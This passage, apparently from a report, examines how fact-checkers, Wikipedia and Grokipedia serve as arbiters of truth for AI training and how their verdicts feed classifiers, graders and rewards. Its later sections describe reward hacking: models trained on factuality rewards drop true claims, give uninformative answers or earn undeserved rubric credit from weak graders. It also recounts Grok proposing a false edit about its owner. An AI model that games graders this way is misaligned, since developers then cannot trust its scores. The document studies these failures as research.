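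A person who reads both articles will nearly always find them compatible, as the single conflict suggests, but a program that downloads only the ratings will find conflicts in 30.4% of the shared claims. Researchers have also converted the ratings in different ways. Chuai, Zhao and colleagues (2023) counted "half true" as false in *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?*, though their results held when they left mixed ratings out. Pilarski, Solovev and Pröllochs (2023) converted ratings to a five-point scale in *Community Notes vs. Snoping* and put the middle score in neither category. A developer also has to decide how to treat these middle ratings, where Lim found the least agreement.

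Two other comparisons support the same conclusion. Altuncu and colleagues report that five organisations produced 142 overlapping fact-checks in Brazil's 2022 election and agreed on 97 of them, or 68%. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared how the Post and PolitiFact rated Donald Trump's statements as president. The two outlets agreed moderately on how deceptive a statement was and almost completely on whether it was false. The Post had covered 77.4% of the statements PolitiFact checked, a far larger overlap than Lim found. The Post was trying to log every false or misleading claim Trump made, so overlap depends heavily on how thoroughly each outlet covers a speaker.

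People who aren't professional fact-checkers can also reach similar conclusions to those who are. Pilarski and colleagues compared 25,912 Community Notes, written by users of Twitter (now X), with 52,505 replies in which users linked to a professional fact-check. The two groups rarely picked the same post, but when they did, their assessments largely agreed. The researchers included every English-language note from the pilot period that they could still match to a post, even those that other users hadn't rated helpful enough to display.

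Such agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how often each group called a post misleading. If each group independently called a random 90% of posts misleading, they would still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of posts, with a kappa of zero. People seldom fact-check posts they consider accurate, so chance agreement is probably high in this data. Anyone comparing two arbiters should ask for the full table of verdicts as well as the percentage agreement.

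### Which claims fact-checkers choose

The studies differ on how often fact-checkers agree, but nearly all find that they choose different claims to check. Allein and Moens describe a dataset drawn from four debates in the 2016 American campaign, with selections from nine fact-checking sources. Only one of 880 sentences was chosen by all nine. Altuncu and colleagues gathered 118,112 claims from 39 organisations that publish in English and found that 7,327, about 6%, overlapped with a claim another organisation had checked. An auditor therefore can't find a second opinion there on the remaining claims, roughly 94% of the collection.

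Politics may affect the choice of arbiter. Chuai and colleagues studied 35,014 statements that PolitiFact and Snopes checked between 2008 and 2023. False statements were 88.1% more likely than true ones to mention a Democratic politician and 26.5% less likely to mention a Republican. A false rumour about Nancy Pelosi counts as a mention of a Democrat, whoever started it. The false statements that named politicians were also more likely to favour Republicans.

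Critics could read this as evidence that fact-checkers look for falsehoods that hurt Democrats, but it could also mean that more such falsehoods were circulating, which other research on American social media makes plausible. Data on checked claims can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because that would require a random sample of the claims people were making, including those no fact-checker chose. Either way, a classifier trained on these verdicts could learn to treat a Democrat's name as a sign of falsehood.

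Singh, Masud and Chakraborty (2024), in *Independent fact-checking organizations exhibit a departure from political neutrality*, used GPT-3.5 to label how fact-checking articles portrayed each politician or party. They then subtracted the negative portrayals from the positive ones and divided by the total, giving a score from −1 to 1, with 0 as neutral. PolitiFact scored −0.10 overall and −0.48 for Trump, while Snopes scored −0.28 overall and −0.61 for Trump. In India, OpIndia was about 34 times as negative towards the opposition Congress party as towards the ruling BJP, while two other outlets were somewhat less negative towards Congress.

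These scores don't measure accuracy, and they count equal criticism as neutral. If one politician makes more false statements than another, an accurate fact-checker will publish more articles that make him look bad. The comparison within India is more informative, because three outlets covering the same politics differed so widely. Even there, OpIndia might have rated every claim correctly but used party to choose which claims to check.

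The most obvious selection effect is that many political claims never get checked. Duke Reporters' Lab reviewed fact-checking of the 2022 American elections and found big gaps in coverage below the national level. If a developer treats "no fact-check found" as a sign that a claim is true, a state legislator will look more truthful than a president because nobody checked the legislator.

### How accurate Wikipedia is

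Wikipedia covers much more, and researchers can sample it. The best-known test of its accuracy is Jim Giles's *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head* (2005), for the journal Nature. Specialists reviewed 42 pairs of science articles from Wikipedia and Encyclopaedia Britannica without knowing which was which. They found four serious errors in each encyclopedia, plus 162 smaller errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four and three per article. Britannica disputed the method and many of the findings, and Nature stood by the comparison. The comparison is now 21 years old, covers only science, and doesn't adjust for article length.

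In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025), Semnani and colleagues looked for places where Wikipedia contradicts itself, which can reveal an error without an outside answer key. Their system takes a fact from one article, searches the rest of the encyclopedia for related passages, and uses a language model to judge whether any of them contradict it. People then review the candidates. From a random sample, the researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict another fact there.

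The share of false facts could be lower or higher than 3.3%. It could be lower because one wrong date can contradict several correct ones, and higher because an error contradicts nothing if it appears in only one article or if every article repeats it. These contradictions reach AI systems through datasets built from Wikipedia. They affected 7.3% of the examples in FEVEROUS, a successor to the FEVER dataset that uses Wikipedia's tables as well as its text. In such cases, the "correct" label depends on which article an annotator happened to open.

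The method is promising for an auditor because it scales. Experienced Wikipedia editors who used the system found 64.7% more inconsistencies in the same time. It still needed people in 2025, when the best fully automatic detector scored 75.1% on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

### Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by a model

Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, launched Grokipedia in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia. The company's language model, Grok, writes the articles and accepts or rejects edits, so the site shows what happens to an encyclopedia when one owner's model replaces a community of editors. Grokipedia would be an outside arbiter for other developers, but not for SpaceXAI, which would be grading Grok against Grok's own articles.

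Much of Grokipedia's content came from Wikipedia. *What did Elon change?* (2025), the first full-scale comparison of the two, covers 883,858 Grokipedia articles, nearly the whole site at the time. Indicator, a publication about online deception, reports that more than half of the entries largely follow Wikipedia, while a smaller group, often on sensitive subjects, was heavily rewritten with weaker sources. An auditor who tested a random sample could therefore give Grokipedia a good score mostly for text taken from Wikipedia, and miss the articles where the two differ.

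In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta cites a count by Indicator in which nearly 22% of the Grokipedia articles relied on "blacklisted" sources, compared with 2.0% on Wikipedia. The blacklist is Wikipedia's own, which gives Wikipedia an advantage. But DiResta also found that Grokipedia's article on vaccines and autism gave prominence to discredited researchers with retracted papers and left it unclear whether vaccines cause autism. The evidence is clearly against a link, so the article fails by any reasonable standard.

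In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026), PolitiFact founder Bill Adair counted 32 errors in Grokipedia's 5,600-word entry about him, which was labelled "fact-checked by Grok", and none in Wikipedia's 700-word entry. Only seven of the 32 were details that Grok seemed to have invented. A second Grokipedia entry merged him with a baseball player of the same name. This is one person's biography, though he is unusually well placed to judge it. He also praised Grok for finding details and context that Wikipedia lacked. Wikipedia's article contained no criticism of his work.

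DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, examined 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits. Grok had typically decided on a suggestion in about three minutes, but they found no decisions after about 24 April 2026, and 13,002 suggestions were waiting. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after that date to check for unrecorded updates, and found no changes to the main text. As of August, the SpaceX article still didn't mention the company's June stock market listing, although several readers had suggested adding it.

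The edit log had problems too. After an apparent mass rewrite in March, the site relabelled many accepted edits as rejected, even where the new text seemed to include them. Nine of ten approved edits to the article on the actress Prunella Scales later appeared as rejected. An auditor who used the log to calculate Grokipedia's correction rate in February and again in August would have got different results for the same edits.

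Grokipedia started accepting edits again in September and had a redesigned version out by 1 October, according to IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. The halt in editing therefore lasted about five months. Errors on Wikipedia can stay uncorrected for longer than that, but editing across the whole site would halt only if thousands of editors stopped at once.

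Single ownership also creates a conflict of interest. In January 2026, Grok suggested adding to Musk's entry that he had never been mentioned in the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, according to Columbia Journalism Review. The proposed sentence was false, because a batch released the day before had mentioned him several times, though a mention does not imply wrongdoing. Grok also decides whether to accept suggested edits. Wikipedia discourages people from editing articles about themselves, which is why Adair did not edit his.

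### What an auditor should record

The arbiter's record should start with its accuracy on a sample of claims like those the developer will send. An auditor can use claims that later events or records have settled, as in Goldman's eclipse example, and have specialists who don't know the arbiter's verdicts judge the rest. The auditor should sample true claims separately, because an archive of published fact-checks contains too few of them to show how often the arbiter calls a true claim false. The likelihood ratio depends heavily on that rate.

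The sample also has to be large. Suppose, as in the earlier example, the arbiter catches 90% of false claims, and the auditor finds that it calls 5% of the sampled true claims false. The table shows the remaining uncertainty as 95% confidence intervals, treating the 90% as known. The last column applies to a claim that had a 5% chance of being false before the verdict.

| True claims sampled | Wrongly called false | Plausible error rate | Likelihood ratio of a "false" verdict | Chance the claim is false after the verdict |
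|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 2.7% to 9.0% | 10 to 33 | 35% to 63% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 3.8% to 6.5% | 14 to 24 | 42% to 55% |

A sample of 200 claims is too small for the auditor to tell whether a "false" verdict on such a claim is more likely to be right or wrong, and even 1,000 is not quite enough. An arbiter that is excellent on vaccines may be poor on tax policy, so the auditor should at least separate the topics where mistakes would do the most harm, even though splitting the sample makes each estimate less certain still.

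Coverage is easier to measure. The auditor can take a few thousand real questions from users and count how many the arbiter has ruled on, by subject, country and language. The record should keep "checked and found true" separate from "never checked".

When measuring an arbiter's agreement with its peers, the auditor should record the arbiter's original ratings, the rule for converting them, and both kappa and the raw percentage agreement. Noting which sources each arbiter cited also helps, because two fact-checkers who both relied on one agency's press release provide less confirmation than two who examined the data separately.

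An auditor can easily test the correction process by reporting some documented errors, including a few that favour the arbiter's owner or funders, and recording how long each correction takes and whether the old verdict remains visible. Grokipedia's changing log is a good reason to save dated copies of verdicts instead of relying on the arbiter to preserve its own history.

The record should list the arbiter's funders, their shares of its budget and the dates their contracts end. Funding affects both whom the arbiter might want to please and whether it will survive. Duke Reporters' Lab (2026) counted 10 new fact-checking projects in 2025 and more than 30 that stopped posting, leaving 437 active worldwide on 1 June 2026. The Washington Post dropped its Fact Checker column after almost 20 years, so developers can no longer get new verdicts from one of the two outlets that Lim compared.

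## Connecting verdicts to classifiers, graders and rewards

After choosing an arbiter, developers mostly connect its verdicts to the model in four ways: they train classifiers on the verdicts, grade answers against a reference work, give the model approved documents to read, or turn the result of a check into a reward. Any of these can add mistakes that the arbiter didn't make.

### Copying labels and predicting them

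The simplest way to use a verdict is to copy it, as Facebook's software did when it applied fact-checkers' warnings to copies of the posts they had rated. Copying multiplies mistaken verdicts as well as correct ones. If fact-checkers rate 1,000 posts and get 950 right, and the software finds 1,000 copies of each, the platform has a million labels, of which 50,000 are wrong because of 50 mistaken verdicts. If the platform has recorded which verdict produced each label, it can fix all 50,000 labels by correcting those 50 verdicts.

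Those labels can mislead a developer who trains a classifier on them, because they contain only 1,000 separate judgments. If copies of one post land in both the training and test data, the classifier can score well by recognising posts it has already seen. The developer can avoid this by keeping all copies of a post on the same side of the split.

Matching posts to a ruling can also produce errors when the ruling is right. Someone who shares a doctored photograph to warn friends about it posts the same image as someone who believes it. Looser matching catches more rewordings of a false claim, but also more posts that merely resemble it.

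A classifier does more than copy a verdict, because it predicts one for a claim that no fact-checker has examined. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the test of 15 models that the Stanford Cyber Policy Center described, measured how well language models can predict PolitiFact's six ratings. When the standard models received only the claim and the name of whoever made it, their macro F1 scores were between about 0.1 and 0.3. For each rating, F1 combines the share of a model's predictions of that rating that are right with the share of claims with that rating that it finds. Macro F1 averages this over the six ratings, and a perfect score is 1. In an earlier test that the paper cites, GPT-3 matched PolitiFact nearly 70% of the time when researchers reduced the ratings to true and false, but with two options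 a model can score at least 50% by always giving the more common answer. All these models date from early 2025 or before. Newer ones store more knowledge, but none can contain a fact-check published after its training.

Even an accurate classifier can fail when a developer uses it on a different kind of text. For example, a classifier might catch 90% of false claims (its sensitivity) and pass 90% of true ones (its specificity). Fact-checkers mostly pick doubtful claims, so 80% of the claims in their archive might be false, compared with perhaps 5% in ordinary text. The table shows how the classifier would sort 10,000 claims from each source.

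| | Fact-checkers' archive | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 8,000 | 500 |
| False claims the classifier flags | 7,200 | 450 |
| True claims | 2,000 | 9,500 |
| True claims the classifier flags | 200 | 950 |
| Share of flags that are right | 97% | 32% |

The classifier gets 90% of the claims right in both columns, so its accuracy score doesn't reveal the problem. By the same arithmetic, an arbiter's "false" verdict is doubtful when most of the claims are true. A classifier that imitates the arbiter will usually be less accurate than the arbiter.

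If the developer uses this classifier to filter ordinary training text, it will remove 950 true claims along with 450 false ones. The true claims it removes will tend to be the ones that look most like falsehoods, such as passages that repeat the claim about the MMR vaccine and autism in order to rebut it. The classifier would have to wrongly flag only about 0.5% of true claims, instead of 10%, for 90% of its flags on ordinary text to be right while it still caught 90% of the false claims. A developer who can't get close to that rate can still use the flags to decide what a person or a slower check should look at next.

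### Checking an answer one claim at a time

A long answer can contain dozens of claims, some true and some false, so a single label for the whole answer is imprecise. Early benchmarks avoided this problem by using short questions and a fixed answer key. TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released in 2021, has about 800 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. About 60% of the sources listed for its correct answers are Wikipedia pages. Wikipedia is probably reliable enough on what happens to an earthworm cut in half, but less so on disputed politics or facts that change. Many developers have since reported TruthfulQA scores as a measure of truthfulness, although the scores partly measure agreement with Wikipedia.

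Min and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, developed a way to grade free text, which they tried out on biographies. It works as follows:

1. A language model splits the answer into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. "She was born in Leeds in 1931" becomes a claim about the place and a claim about the year.
2. Software finds passages in a chosen reference, such as Wikipedia, that bear on each claim.
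3. A language model decides whether the passages support the claim.
4. The score is the number of supported claims divided by the number of claims in the answer.

In *FActScore*, ChatGPT scored 58% when human annotators checked its claims against a reference. The automatic version estimated such scores with an error below 2%, and grading 6,500 answers with it replaced human work that would have cost $26,000. That error is the difference between the software's estimates and the scores from people using the same reference, so it doesn't include any errors in the reference. *FActScore* explicitly defines its score relative to a given source of knowledge instead of a single global truth. A developer who reads the score as the share of claims that are true is assuming that the reference is correct.

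*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, lists three more assumptions: whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate, every claim counts equally, and the pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. The last assumption is false of Wikipedia, which Semnani and colleagues found contradicts itself in places. Counting every claim equally simplifies the arithmetic but is an odd way to judge an answer, because a wrong middle name lowers a biography's score as much as a false report of a criminal conviction.

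People often ask chatbots to write more than a list of facts. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) criticizes earlier graders for treating every statement, including advice and opinion, as something that can be proved true or false. Its grader, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims. *VeriFastScore* (2025), which describes a faster version, defines a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state with enough detail to identify what it is about. VeriScore also looks for evidence with Google Search instead of in Wikipedia, so it can grade answers on far more subjects. The developer then relies on whatever pages a search engine ranks highly instead of an encyclopedia, and nobody has checked how reliable that source has been.

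*FActScore* measures only precision, the share of the claims in an answer that have support. A model can therefore raise its score by saying less. VeriScore adds a measure of how much the answer covers. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, write it out as

P = S / T

R = min(S / K, 1)

F1 = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

where T is the number of claims in the answer, S is the number with support, and K is the number of correct claims one would expect in a good answer of that kind. Choosing K is awkward, because nobody has a complete list of the facts that belong in an answer. The original version used the median number of claims that the grader extracted from answers in each dataset. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, call this constant "semi-arbitrary" and report the number of supported claims instead.

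### Giving the model an approved collection

A developer can also leave the verdicts as text and let the model read them. In July 2026, Feldman, Harris and colleagues tested this in *Healthier LLMs* with British public health guidance. They cut 687 government documents into 5,358 passages and used 7,929 multiple-choice questions that a language model had written from individual passages. For each question, software searched the collection and put the closest passages into the prompt.

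When given the passages, 10 of the 11 models answered between 95.6% and 99.5% of the questions correctly. The other, a very small model, scored much lower, at 66.4%. In earlier work, the best score without retrieval was 92.5%, from GPT-4.5, a much larger model. People who could briefly use a search engine scored 88%. The model that wrote the questions had the highest score with retrieval, and having written them may have helped it, but several others reached about 99%.

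Multiple-choice questions can overstate a model's understanding, since it can rule out wrong options without fully understanding the guidance. Feldman and colleagues therefore asked 760 of the questions without options and had another model, GPT-OSS-120B, judge the answers. The medium and large models typically covered the key points and wrote clearly in about 88% to 97% of their answers. But even the best model was faithful to the guidance in only 64% of its answers, meaning that it added no claim or advice beyond the relevant passage. Some of the additions may have been harmless, because the judge saw only that passage and so also marked down advice that appeared elsewhere in the official guidance.

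A developer who approves a collection should audit both the documents and the search software, because both affect what the model will rely on. The best search method ranked the right passage first for 80% of the questions and in the top ten for 99%, while some weaker methods did much worse. Answers were less faithful when the right passage ranked lower.

The study also gives reason for caution about automatic judges. Two human reviewers rated 100 of the free-form answers, and the researchers compared their ratings with the judge's using Cohen's kappa, where 0 again means agreement no better than chance.

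| What the raters assessed | The two reviewers with each other | The judge with each reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness: the answer adds nothing to the passage | 0.60 | 0.64 and 0.71 |
| Completeness: it includes the key points | 0.76 | 0.59 and 0.57 |
| Factual consistency: it states the guidance accurately | 0.46 | 0.06 and 0.17 |

The judge was as good as a person at noticing additions but barely better than chance at noticing misstatements. A developer who rewarded a model on this judge's scores could teach it to stick to the guidance but could hardly teach it to state the guidance accurately. All the questions came from the guidance, so the study can't show what a model does when the approved documents don't cover a user's question.

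DeVerna and colleagues found an even larger benefit from an approved collection. They built a database of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles and gave each model the three, six or nine that best matched the claim. Macro F1 rose by 233% on average, and GPT-4o reached 0.90. However, every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the search put the right summary among the first six 98% of the time. The models largely had to recognise the matching summary and repeat its rating, much as Facebook's software did with copied posts.

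That ability is useful to a developer when a fact-check exists. But DeVerna and colleagues also conclude that the models are limited by access to the right information, not by their reasoning about it. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because they never gave the models PolitiFact's evidence without its verdict. The web search results leave a similar doubt. Search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but 46% of that model's answers linked directly to the PolitiFact article on the claim. Google's Gemini models rarely cited any page and did worse with search than without.

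If a developer doesn't fix a collection of sources, the search system determines it. Jacques, Datuowei and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources*, put 100 common health questions to ChatGPT in January 2026, asked for sources each time, and classified the 615 pages it cited. Established institutions, which they defined to include Wikipedia and news outlets, supplied 75.7%. Ten organisations supplied 52.8%, led by Wikipedia at 10.7%, the Mayo Clinic at 9.9% and the Cleveland Clinic at 9.8%. Most of these sources are respectable, but nearly a quarter of the citations went to commercial health sites and the websites of individual practices, which a developer with an approved list could have left out.

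*OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) took the opposite approach and hid fact-checkers' work from the model. The small, 8-billion-parameter model can search the web and open pages up to 30 times before it rules on a claim. The software blocks professional fact-checking sites and any page dated after the claim, so the model has to find evidence that was available at the time. It can answer that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, is conflicting, or is insufficient. Across six benchmarks, its answers matched the benchmarks' answers 70.39% of the time on average, more often than those of the other systems in the comparison.

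*OpenFC*'s average of 70% can't be compared directly with GPT-4o's 0.90, because the claims, ratings and measures all differ. That average is too low for a final verdict, but *OpenFC* attempts a harder and more useful task, since most claims have no existing fact-check. It also records its searches and the pages it found, so a reviewer can follow them.

*OpenFC* blocks the fact-checkers' sites, which keeps their verdicts out of the model's evidence, but it still uses those verdicts in training. Wang and colleagues first trained the model on example investigations, keeping only those that ended in the benchmark's verdict. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the model could earn up to 1.2 points, with 1 point for matching that verdict and the rest for well-formed output and efficient searching. If a benchmark verdict is wrong, training pushes the model towards reading the evidence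 in whatever way leads to the wrong answer.

### Turning a check into a reward

Once a grader's score becomes the reward, any gap between the grader's reference and the truth starts to change what the model writes.

Suppose a model writes a biography containing 20 claims. The reference page supports 17 of them, two are true but not on the page, and one is false. The grader gives a score of 17/20, or 85%, although 95% of the claims are true. The table shows what happens if the model leaves out some of the three unsupported claims. The VeriScore column uses K = 20. The last column is 1 if the reference page contradicts nothing in the answer and 0 otherwise, assuming the page contradicts the false claim.

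| The model leaves out | Claims that are true | Supported share | VeriScore F1 | Contradiction rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 85% | 85.0% | 0 |
| The false claim | 100% | 89.5% | 87.2% | 1 |
| The two true but absent claims | 94.4% | 94.4% | 89.5% | 0 |
| All three | 100% | 100% | 91.9% | 1 |

If the reward is the share of claims that the page supports, the model gains more by dropping the two true claims missing from the page than by dropping the false one, even though this makes the biography slightly less accurate. VeriScore's measure of coverage doesn't prevent this, because it counts only supported claims. Under either measure, the model does best by including only claims that the page supports.

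A model can't know exactly what the page contains, so it would learn which kinds of detail tend to lose points. These are likely to be details that encyclopedias leave out, such as minor works or local history, and people with short pages would get the thinnest biographies. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) saw the general pattern in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, where models trained on *FActScore* consistently gave up coverage for precision. Their method sorts claims into those that a July 2025 copy of Wikipedia supports, those it refutes, and those on which it has too little information. They train only on the first two groups, so a claim's absence from Wikipedia doesn't count as evidence that it is false.

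A reward can also go wrong by ignoring whether the answer is any use. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, who work at Meta, used this reward for answers in the correct format:

reward = S / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μB

S and T again stand for supported and total claims. The first term rewards precision, with 1 added to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail, and the logarithm makes each extra claim worth less than the one before. B is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer over the untrained model's, and 0 otherwise. The developer sets λ and μ to decide how much detail and general quality count.

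They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with different parts of the formula switched on. "Preferred" in the table is how often a separate judge, GPT-4o, chose the trained model's answer over the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
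| Precision and quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The model with the best factual scores produced the least preferred answers because it padded them with correct but less relevant statements. Adding the quality term lowered precision by a few points and fixed most of this problem. No people rated the answers, so the whole comparison depends on automatic judges, but the researchers used different models for training and for the final evaluation.

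Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used the contradiction rule from the biography example. They call it a binary retrieval-augmented reward:

r(x, y) = 1 if the grader finds no contradiction between the answer y to question x and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise

This rule doesn't penalize the model for claims that the documents don't mention, whether true or false, so how strict it is depends on how thorough the documents are. It also rewards "I don't know", because that answer contradicts nothing.

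Under this rule, longer answers are less likely to earn the reward. If each claim independently had a 5% chance of being wrong, an answer with 20 claims would have no errors 36% of the time, and one with 50 claims only 8% of the time. The easiest way to earn the reward is therefore to write very little. Chen, Asai and colleagues limit this with a penalty for moving too far from the original model's behaviour. When they set the penalty too low in one test, the model began giving short, uninformative answers.

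With a suitable penalty, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's share of unsupported claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, and its share of wrong answers to short questions fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 to 8.6). The model seems to have dropped mostly claims it was likely to get wrong. But "correct" again meant that retrieved documents supported the claim, so some of the roughly 16 unsupported claims dropped per biography may have been true.

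Chen, Asai and colleagues found that a VeriScore reward reduced errors less than the binary rule and made answers to general requests much worse. Their description of the VeriScore reward includes no quality term like Meta's, so they may have tested a weak version of it. Luo and colleagues later trained four models with each reward and graded them by VeriScore F1, which gives credit for coverage. On every model, the scores for the two rewards were within about 0.7 points of each other. Neither reward improved the two smaller Qwen models by more than 0.2 points, though both raised the Llama model's score by more than 6. These were baselines in a paper that proposes a different method, and VeriScore F1 is similar to the VeriScore reward. Still, the results suggest that the choice of reward matters less than the first comparison implied, and that part of the gain in precision came from models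 saying less.

### Weighting a verdict by its evidence

All of these rewards take the grader's decision at face value. A grader can accept a claim just because it sounds plausible, without having found anything in the documents to support it. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *FARCA*, try to detect this by taking the evidence away. For each claim:

1. The grader reads the evidence and gives a support score h between 0 and 1, which becomes r = 2h − 1, so that 1 means full support and −1 means rejection.
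2. Software removes the evidence sentences most similar to the claim, and the grader scores the claim again, giving r′.
3. The change, Δ = |r − r′|, measures how far the verdict depended on those sentences.
4. The change sets a weight, w = 1 / (1 + e^(−(Δ − m)/τ)), where m is the median change in a calibration sample and τ controls how sharply the weight rises.
5. The claim contributes w × r to the reward.

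The next table works through three claims with m = 0.4 and τ = 0.2, values chosen for illustration.

| Claim | h with all the evidence | h after removal | Δ | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The page supports it | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.88 | +0.70 |
| The grader accepts it either way | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.1 | 0.18 | +0.15 |
| The page doesn't mention it | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.12 | −0.10 |

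The grader is equally confident about the first two claims, but the reward for the second is about a fifth as large. The third row suggests that the weighting would also reduce the penalty for true claims that the reference omits, since removing sentences unrelated to a claim changes little. It would reduce the penalty for false claims that the reference omits just as much.

Xie and colleagues tested the weights by having people annotate verdicts from three graders, using a model's reasoning on 100 questions. For all three graders, verdicts that depended more on the key evidence were more often right. This supports the basic idea, though the sample is small. The method could still undervalue a well-documented claim, because removing a few sentences won't change the verdict much if the page repeats the fact in several places.

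*FARCA* also assigns credit more precisely. It records which words in the model's reasoning produced each claim and adjusts training for those words, so that a correct statement isn't penalized for a false one beside it. But if the evidence is wrong, a grader that follows it closely will produce a wrong verdict that depends heavily on it, and the method will give that mistake a high weight. *FARCA* takes its evidence from Wikipedia and is evaluated partly on TruthfulQA, so some errors in Wikipedia could go undetected in both training and testing.

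### What training does to a grader's mistakes

Developers usually measure a grader's error rate before training starts. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of imperfect graders and concluded that the kind of error matters more than the rate. If the errors are random, the useful part of the reward shrinks by the factor

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

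A grader that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones has J = 0.8, so the model still learns in the right direction, but more slowly. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the maths questions, and the model still scored 72% on a standard test, compared with 76% when no rewards were reversed. Tolerance varies between models, and another model collapsed when they reversed 30%.

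An arbiter's mistakes are systematic. If a fact-checker has wrongly rated a claim false, the model loses reward every time it makes that claim, and more training won't average the mistake away. Gupta and Joshi found that errors tied to particular questions either slowly erode accuracy or stay contained. The most damaging errors are those a model can learn to trigger by how it answers. They can stall training or ruin the model, sometimes even when they are rare at the start.

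Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues studied this process in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, each with a rubric listing what a good answer should contain. A grader decided which items the answer satisfied. Before training, the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83% of rubric items in medicine and 76% in science. The strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both.

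At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the items for which the model had just started to receive credit and counted how many the whole panel rejected.

| Grader used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of training with the weak grader, most of the model's newly earned credit was undeserved. The reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off, so a developer who watched only the reward would have thought training was going well. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the model trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end. The panel can make mistakes, but these estimates are cautious because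 they count only unanimous rejections.

The cheap grader's 83% agreement rate was measured on answers from a model that had not yet trained against it, so the rate alone is not enough to justify approving the grader. Developers also need to measure agreement during training, on the model's latest answers and with a different grader as the reference.

Running three leading models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a cheaper signal. They had the model write answers with the rubric, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without it. This gap should close as the model learns the rubric's requirements. In all four training runs, the gap closely followed the panel's scores, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak grader, it stopped closing at around the point where real improvement stopped. A developer could use this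 signal to decide when to end training.

Problems remained even with a better grader. Judges who used the rubric preferred the model trained with the strong grader, but judges who compared the answers without it preferred the original model. The trained model covered more of the listed points, but its answers became less accurate, relevant and concise. The rubrics mostly rewarded the presence of particular content, so the model could add false or irrelevant statements with little effect on its score. A model could do the same with an arbiter's verdicts wherever the arbiter hasn't ruled. The contradiction rule is the most vulnerable to this because it misses any falsehood the documents don't address.

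## Measuring errors shared by the arbiter and the model

An outside check can catch a model's mistake only if the checker doesn't make the same mistake. When a model states a falsehood that the arbiter also accepts, the grader passes it and the model gets its reward. The developer sees two sources agree, just as they would if both were right. *False agreement* occurs when two checkers accept the same false claim. Its frequency depends on how often each checker errs and on their *error correlation*, meaning how much more often they err on the same claims than they would if their errors were independent.

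### How often both accept the same falsehood

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula

false agreement = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1 − p1))·√(p2(1 − p2))

where p1 and p2 are the shares of false claims that each checker accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance. The second is the extra overlap from shared mistakes, and it vanishes when ρ is 0.

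Suppose a model accepts 10% of false claims and the arbiter accepts 5%. The table shows what happens to 10,000 false claims.

| How the errors are related | False claims both accept | Share of false claims | Model's 1,000 mistakes that the arbiter catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 50 | 0.5% | 950 |
| Moderately correlated (ρ = 0.3) | 246 | 2.5% | 754 |
| The model repeats every mistake the arbiter makes | 500 | 5% | 500 |

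False agreement can't exceed 5%, because the arbiter accepts only 5% of false claims. Neither the model's error rate nor the arbiter's changes across the three rows, so a developer who knows only those rates can't detect a tenfold difference in shared mistakes.

A less accurate arbiter can therefore be the better second check. An arbiter that accepted 24% of false claims, but whose errors were independent of the model's, would leave 2.4% false agreement, slightly less than the far more accurate arbiter in the second row. It would still be a bad choice for anyone relying on it alone.

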